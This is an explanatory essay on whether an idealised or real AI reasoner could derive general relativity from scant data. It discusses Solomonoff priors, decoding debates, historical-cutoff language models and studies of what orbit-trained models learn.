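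The programmer's choice mixes up two kinds of prior. Solomonoff induction favours short programs, however long they take to run. Other priors also favour fast ones. A measure named after the mathematician Leonid Levin adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so doubling the running time counts against a program as much as one extra bit of length. General relativity is short to state but slow to compute, so it does much better when only length counts. Physicists mostly judge fundamental laws by length. They admire the theory of the force inside atomic nuclei for its short equations, although solving them is extremely hard. Constant acceleration is both short and fast, so either prior favours it for three frames of an apple.

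The laws are also only part of a hypothesis about a video. A program that reproduces the pixels must describe the camera, the light and the apple, and specify how the laws produce an image from them. One commenter guessed that the laws would fit in less than a kilobyte and that the rest might take a megabyte. If so, a hypothesis with stranger laws could be shorter overall because its description of the camera is slightly simpler.

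Complexity also depends on the programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives an example. In an ordinary language, a string of zeros is simpler than a string that starts with zeros and then switches to ones, but in a more contrived, equally powerful language, the reverse is true. After seeing the same run of zeros, users of the two languages would predict different continuations.

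A string's complexities in two programming languages differ by at most C, the length of a translator between the languages. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies this limit, the invariance theorem, to LISP and Python, and notes that C may be large but becomes irrelevant for long enough strings.

Three frames may not contain enough evidence to outweigh the choice of language for describing the theories. Changing the language can lengthen one theory's description by up to C bits and shorten its rival's by up to C bits, so it can move the log odds between them by up to 2C bits. If C is 1,000, the data may have to supply 2,000 bits to cancel that effect. The apple video supplies almost no evidence to distinguish Newton's theory from Einstein's, however many megabytes it fills. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* likewise warns that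 the invariance theorem, which guarantees the limit C, is little help with small samples.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* proposes putting prior knowledge, up to all of science, in front of the new data. The combined string is then so long that the choice of language hardly affects the predictions. But a reasoner given all of science would get its physics from that science, not from a few frames of an apple. Without that prior knowledge, the probability of general relativity after three frames depends on which language is chosen. Solomonoff induction includes the theory among its hypotheses whatever the choice, because every general-purpose language can express it.

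### From pixels to a scene

So far the reasoner has known that it is looking at a picture. In June 2022, members of LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, debated whether it could even work that out. One thought a patient, mathematically minded programmer could get surprisingly far with a single frame. The numbers in an uncompressed image nearly repeat every three values and again after each row, which suggests a grid with three values per cell. The programmer could then try many short programs that might produce such a grid. A program that traces rays of light through a simple three-dimensional scene would eventually fit better than one that paints flat shapes.

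The next steps move from geometry to optics. A lens bends different colours by different amounts, leaving faint coloured fringes at edges. These fringes could show that the three values measure the same kind of thing at different frequencies. If the apple is in sunlight, the balance of colours might point to the law for how hot objects glow. A sensitive enough sensor might also pick up the dark lines that particular elements leave in sunlight, which are clues to quantum physics. Under the 2023 critique, another commenter proposed a similar route from light to the equations of electromagnetism and then to relativity.

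Opponents objected that someone who already knows about cameras and sunlight finds these steps far more obvious than a newcomer would. titotal later questioned the optics as well. A webcam records only the total light that passes through each of three coloured filters, and nobody can reconstruct a full spectrum from three totals. The other commenter in that exchange agreed that this would be hard.

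The main counterexample in the 2022 dispute was a megabyte of telemetry, the stream of readings that a machine sends about itself. An ordinary zip program can compress such a file, so it has structure that a reasoner can find. But that structure may not reveal what the bytes mean. Four bytes might hold one whole number, one decimal number or readings from two matching sensors, and turning them into a temperature might require a calibration table that isn't in the file. The two sides also discussed a file of 1,209,600 zero bytes, recorded by a pressure sensor on the Hubble Space Telescope once a second for two weeks. Someone could predict every byte and still not know what the sensor measured, because the same file could hold 604,800 one-byte readings from each of two sensors, or 302,400 four-byte readings from one, in any unit of pressure.

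The apple video has the same problem with units, because it gives the acceleration in pixels per frame per frame. To convert this to metres per second squared, the reasoner needs to know the time between frames and the size of something in the picture. The reasoner could have the right form for a law of falling and still not know how long a real apple takes to fall from a table.

Defenders replied that images are much easier to decode than telemetry. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so the reasoner can try every possible width for the grid and keep the one that makes vertical neighbours most similar. The critic answered that a mirror image scores just as well on this test, and that there are many possible formats, since 64 bits per pixel can be split into three channels in 1,953 ways, four in 39,711 and five in 595,665. Most of those formats are absurd, though, and developers usually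 give an AI its images as plain arrays of numbers. In the comments on *Contest: An Alien Message* (2022), a challenge that grew out of the dispute, the critic explained that the objection was about arbitrary files and excluded trivial encodings. Decoding is therefore a minor obstacle for an AI whose developers want it to see, though it remains a serious one for a reasoner that receives an unknown file.

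Encryption is the extreme case. If you encrypt a million zeros with a 256-bit key, the result still has a short description (the zeros, the encryption method and the key), so Solomonoff induction would make only a limited number of errors in predicting it. A real reasoner that tried the keys one by one might need 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or about 10⁷⁷. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe the general principle in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*: the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks truly random to any observer who lacks the key and has a realistic amount of computing time. Nature doesn't encrypt falling apples, but the example shows that information can be in the data without a clever enough reasoner being able to extract it. A defender of the apple claim therefore needs some other reason to think the extraction is feasible.

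### The cost of the search

Yudkowsky's theoretical limit assumes unlimited computation. In *That Alien Message* he illustrates it by imagining someone with infinite computing power who simulates every possible universe with simple physics and looks for ones that contain the message. He also writes that he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its sensory data efficiently. So he doesn't claim that a real machine would match Solomonoff induction, and how far short it would fall is an open question.

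Blind search, which checks hypotheses one at a time, would be far too slow. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so finding a particular n-bit hypothesis can take up to 2ⁿ trials. A participant in the 2022 dispute noted that a very compact ray-tracing program takes about 64 bytes, or 512 bits. If every atom in the universe checked one program per nanosecond for 100 billion years, the search would cover programs of only about 357 bits. Each additional bit doubles the work, so doubling the speed would extend the search by only one bit.

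Defenders answered that good reasoners don't search like this. They begin with ideas that have proved useful in mathematics, keep the ones that fit fairly well and improve them. This can shorten the search enormously. If someone can build a 512-bit program in 16 stages of 32 bits, and can tell at each stage whether the new piece is right, an ordinary computer could do the search, because it takes at most 16 × 2³² trials, or about 69 billion, instead of roughly 10¹⁵⁴.

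The saving depends on being able to recognise a partly correct answer. Good encryption is designed to prevent this, so a key with one wrong bit gives output as meaningless as any other wrong key. In physics, a rough theory often gives roughly correct predictions, and its errors show where to look next. Einstein's draft theory, for example, got Mercury's motion wrong by a measurable amount. But constant acceleration already fits the video of the apple to within the camera's error, so the reasoner has no discrepancy to guide it to general relativity and would have to get there through mathematics.

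Limited computation also changes what is worth learning. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules and produces shapes that travel and collide. An observer with unlimited computing power can run the rules, but a limited one does better by learning the shapes and how they behave. A limited reasoner that watched apples would likewise have good reason to learn how objects fall and bounce, and little reason to look for equations it lacked the computing power to solve.

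The objection about computation is the only one that applies even to the modest claim that a superintelligence would consider general relativity. Unlike Solomonoff induction, a physical machine has to find the theory before it can consider it. Riemann's example makes it plausible that a machine could find it through mathematics alone, but the theory would then come mostly from the machine's mathematical ability and very little from the three frames.

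### Watching and experimenting

People learned the laws of physics largely by isolating one variable at a time, and titotal argues that no amount of intelligence replaces this. titotal's example is a 1790s experiment in which the British scientist Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls. He hung a rod with a small ball at each end from a thin wire and placed balls of about 160 kg beside them. The rod could turn only horizontally, so the Earth's downward pull didn't affect the result, and an enclosure kept out draughts. Cavendish could also move the heavy balls to the other side and watch the rod turn the other way, which a draught or a twisted wire wouldn't explain.

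The earlier calculation shows how much such equipment helps. If we replace one of the two apples with a 160 kg ball, the other apple's acceleration towards it is 1,600 times as large. If we also remove the air currents, we can measure the apple's position to a thousandth of a millimetre instead of a millimetre. The expected weight of evidence grows with the square of each improvement, so a single 10-second measurement gives about 3.3 bits instead of about a trillionth of a bit. Getting the same evidence from the original webcam would take about 2.6 trillion measurements, assuming their errors are independent.

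Passive observation can still reveal a lot when the relevant variable is already isolated. Planets move through nearly empty space, where no air hides the effect of gravity, and astronomers found the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century (the critique gives 38) without experimenting on the planet. But they needed precise telescopes and very long records. If a webcam has a 60-degree view and is 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 110 arcseconds, so a century of the unexplained shift would be less than half a pixel. The Sun's bending of starlight, at most 1.75 arcseconds, would be about a sixtieth of a pixel. Commenters pointed out that astronomers infer the composition of stars and the existence of distant planets from very faint signals. titotal replied that they can do so only because of earlier experiments on Earth.

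Besides watching a webcam, a real AI could study centuries of astronomical records and published experiments, and it could run new experiments or ask people to run them. titotal agrees that a real system would be nowhere near as constrained as the one in the thought experiment, and expects that an AI could have deduced the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same experimental results. But titotal maintains that the results have to exist. If no past experiment addressed a question, such as how a new drug acts in the human body, an AI may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to respond, however quickly it can think.

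## What have tests with people and AI models shown?

### The alien message contest

The dispute on LessWrong about decoding led to a test on people in June 2022. A member posted a binary file, presented it as a message from aliens, and gave the forum two weeks to find the process behind it. Readers shared their findings in the comments, and one posted a complete solution after two days.

The file held 2,095 numbers, which a short program had generated from a starting list of 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. The program works its way along the list and adds new numbers to the end. At each step it looks at the next two numbers, x and y. If either is larger than 2, ignoring minus signs, the program adds x/2 to the end and moves on one place. Otherwise it adds three numbers and moves on two places:

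xy + 1, x − y, y − x

The first pair is 1.3 and 2.1, so the fourth number is 0.65. The next pair, 2.1 and −0.5, gives 1.05. The numbers in the third pair, −0.5 and 0.65, are both small enough for the second rule and give 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

Readers first noticed a pattern that repeated every eight bytes, the length of a standard computer format for decimal numbers. When they decoded the bytes that way, every value fell between −4 and 4.2, and the first few were as simple as 1.3 and 2.1. Many numbers were next to their negatives, just as y − x is the negative of x − y, and some were exactly half of an earlier number. Each of these clues made sense before anyone had the whole rule, so readers could tell they were getting closer.

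The file was 134,080 bits long, over fifty times the length of the winning program, which takes about 300 characters, or 2,400 bits. In hindsight, the first 14 numbers (896 bits) contain two uses of the first rule and three of the second, but readers had the whole file. The contest therefore tested whether people could find a rule in plentiful data, which is easier than finding one in scarce data.

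The organiser counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence but thought the puzzle was too easy. It used a number format that programmers already know, although the story about aliens made many readers doubt this at first. The message also contained the system's whole run, whereas three frames of an apple show a tiny part of a much larger system.

The organiser soon posted a harder puzzle, *Challenge*. Its program is about as short as the first puzzle's and uses only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, but it takes nearly ten minutes to run. The organiser expected nobody to solve it, and by May 2024 nobody had posted a solution there. The lack of a solution is weak evidence that the puzzle is hard, because many readers had used up their enthusiasm on the first contest. But the running time alone makes blind search hopeless. Even in a programming language a hundred times faster,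 a computer that ran every candidate to the end would test about 14,400 a day, enough to cover fewer than 14 bits of program. Solomonoff induction would still give the two programs similar priors, because its priors depend only on program length.

### The Einstein test

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test much closer to Yudkowsky's example. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it found general relativity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) had already proposed a test of superintelligence by that name, based on insights of this kind. Several teams have since tried to build models with historical cut-offs, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* by the Chinese journalist 张 (2026), which summarises a feature from *Nature*.

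The 1911 cutoff matters because text from before then could already contain Einstein's starting point. He realised in 1907, while finishing a review article, that acceleration mimics gravity. A model that passed would have shown that it could get from that idea to the finished theory, which took Einstein eight years, including work on a draft that was wrong.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, chose an earlier cut-off and trained his model, Machina Mirabilis, on text written before 1900. He hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. In the version he describes in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model learned first from 22 billion tokens of old text (a token is a word or part of a word) and then from physics texts. Hla then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train it to reason about observations that conflict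 with the physics of the time.

Hla showed the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift and some of these observations, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Such answers were rare, and the model mostly imitated the language of old physics books without working out how the observations were connected.

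Hla made the task easier by picking out the observations that mattered, which physicists in 1900 had to do for themselves. The model was also trained on 22 billion tokens, which would take a person about 375 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) explain how they built a larger model of the same kind. It has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It can't be used for Hassabis's test, because general relativity was 15 years old by then, but they suggest testing such models on later inventions such as the helicopter and the photocopier.

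Levine and colleagues found it difficult to keep later knowledge out of talkie. They filtered its training texts for anachronisms, but an earlier version still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leaks are especially damaging when the test is to find a theory. Einstein's field equation fits on one line, so a single paragraph among billions of words could give a model the answer. A success would therefore be hard to trust, but the test would still be informative if the model failed.

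The talkie project also included a small test of learning from a few examples. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text some short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on web pages, which include code. Their only correct answers were one-line programs and small changes to the examples. One model was shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did slightly better.

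All these historical models are weak by current standards. The talkie team's next goal was to match GPT-3, a model from 2020. Old books also make poor training material because scanning software misreads them. In controlled experiments, models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

Current models know too much physics for the Einstein test, so *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) uses simulated worlds with altered laws. In one world, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 16 rounds of experiments and worked out that doubling the distance halves the attraction, instead of quartering it as in Newton's law. It checked the strength of the force using both the acceleration of test particles and the speed of a ring of orbiting ones. But it missed a constant northward push on everything, and it treated all 26 particles as sources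 of gravity when only one was. Like the inspector in Jaynes's factory, the agent had good evidence for one hypothesis over another but apparently hadn't considered the right one.

### Predicting orbits without finding the force

A model can train on far more data and still not learn a usable law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of planetary positions. The model then predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, which means it accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

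To find out whether the model had also learned about gravity, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to give the strength of the force on each planet. They then used formula-finding software to look for the law behind its answers. The software found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so it didn't depend on distance. When they gave a simpler method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same software recovered Newton's law from its answers every time.

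This comparison is partly unfair to the model. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light apples fall alike, so the planet's positions reveal very little about its mass. But the researchers also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal the ratio of their masses. The model still gave a wrong law, in which the force shrank exponentially with distance.

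In another experiment, they created 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the right answers depended in a simple way on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. They trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared the copies' answers to new cases. A learner that had absorbed Newton's mechanics would give similar answers for planets in similar states. The copies often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones. In Bayesian terms, training on 20 billion tokens had not given the model a prior that favoured Newton's physics.

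*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to the model's design. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that the model learned to cope with its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the model was given. With 100 positions, its internal values matched the shape of each planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they matched the force almost perfectly (about 0.999).

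The model with the longer memory learned Kepler's description of orbits and made better predictions than the one that learned Newton's forces. Both theories give the same ellipses, so the orbits provide hardly any evidence for one over the other. The length of the memory determined which one the model learned. Choosing one length out of a hundred takes fewer than seven bits. Together with the other two changes, this small piece of prior knowledge led a model to learn Newton's forces, which training on 20 billion tokens had not done. But the people who supplied that knowledge already knew Newton's law, and they also had to know what a force was to find it inside the model. The main experiments in both studies used small models trained only on orbits, so they provide little evidence about a reasoner with a broad knowledge of physics.

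### Can compression explain Einstein?

Some researchers think that better design would not be enough. In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Zahavy (2026) argues against the view that scientific discovery is a search for short programs that explain the data. When Einstein began, Newton's law fitted almost every observation. Experiments had shown that an object's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it to about one part in a billion. Astronomers had tried to explain Mercury's unexpected movement by proposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have had almost no errors left to reduce.

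Zahavy thinks Einstein arrived at general relativity by imagining how it would feel to be inside an accelerating box. He calls this kind of step abduction, Peirce's term for inventing an explanation for a surprising fact. He argues that language models can't do this because they have no experience of the physical world, and he hopes AI can gain such experience by acting in simulated worlds. He accepts that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

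Yudkowsky agrees that measurements of gravity played only a small part, but he also counts the form of other physical laws as data. A Bayesian could gain many bits even from a fact that Newton's theory fitted perfectly. Suppose a theory allows any ratio of gravitational to inertial mass from 0.5 to 1.5, with every value equally likely. The probability that the ratio is within one part in a billion of 1 is then 2 in a billion. A theory that requires the two masses to be equal gains log₂(500,000,000), or about 29 bits, over this rival. But a defender of Newton can add a rule that the masses are equal. The rule takes only a few bits to state, so the advantage shrinks to those few bits.

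Zahavy also considers the reply that Einstein was looking for a simpler theory, not a more accurate one. He answers that general relativity looks simple only in hindsight, since the route to it led through abandoned equations and greater complexity. A system that valued short descriptions might have preferred to add the hypothetical planet Vulcan. This is convincing if Mercury is the only evidence, because general relativity then gains only about three bits over a theory with an adjustable shift, and describing curved space takes far more than that. The detours would not affect Solomonoff induction, but they matter to a real reasoner, which has to get from one theory to the next.

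The paper reports no new experiments. Its evidence that language models can't make such leaps comes mainly from the orbit study and 2024 research on their arithmetic mistakes, and models have improved greatly since then.

### What a reward can teach

Reinforcement learning, which Hla used, also has a limit that can be stated in bits. Suppose that a model attempts a problem and learns only whether it passed or failed. If a fraction p of its attempts pass, the average information in each result is:

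H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Attempts that pass | Average bits per attempt | Attempts needed for 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | about 2,100 |
| 1% | 0.08 | about 12,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | about 88,000 |

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit on average. When 1% of attempts pass, each pass carries 6.6 bits of surprise, but each of the far more common failures carries only about 0.014. A model therefore learns the least per attempt from the problems it fails most often.

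Text holds many more bits than a pass-or-fail reward. To test how well talkie predicted the future, Levine and colleagues measured its surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The surprise was roughly one bit per byte and rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. At that rate, a page of 3,000 bytes holds about as much information as the results of 37,000 attempts with a 1% pass rate. Most of that information concerns the choice of words, however, while a reward bears directly on whether the model solved the problem.

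A model can also become much more skilled without receiving many bits from outside. Each of AlphaZero's games of Go ended in a win or a loss, which is at most one bit. But someone who knew the rules and had unlimited time to calculate could work out the best move in every position without playing, so AlphaZero's millions of games would give that person no information about how to play well. AlphaZero's improvement from those games came from calculation.

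### Mathematics without new data

A proof needs no new observations, so mathematics shows how far calculation can go. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit study, considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions instead of relying on brute force. He adds that it still combined ideas from the existing literature and did not make a leap like Einstein's.

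The disproof supports Yudkowsky's view that a better reasoner can get more out of what people already know. It also makes the idea that an AI could arrive at the equations of general relativity through mathematics more plausible. But a mathematician can check a proof without observing the world. Newton's and Einstein's theories are both mathematically consistent, and only observations can show which describes gravity better.
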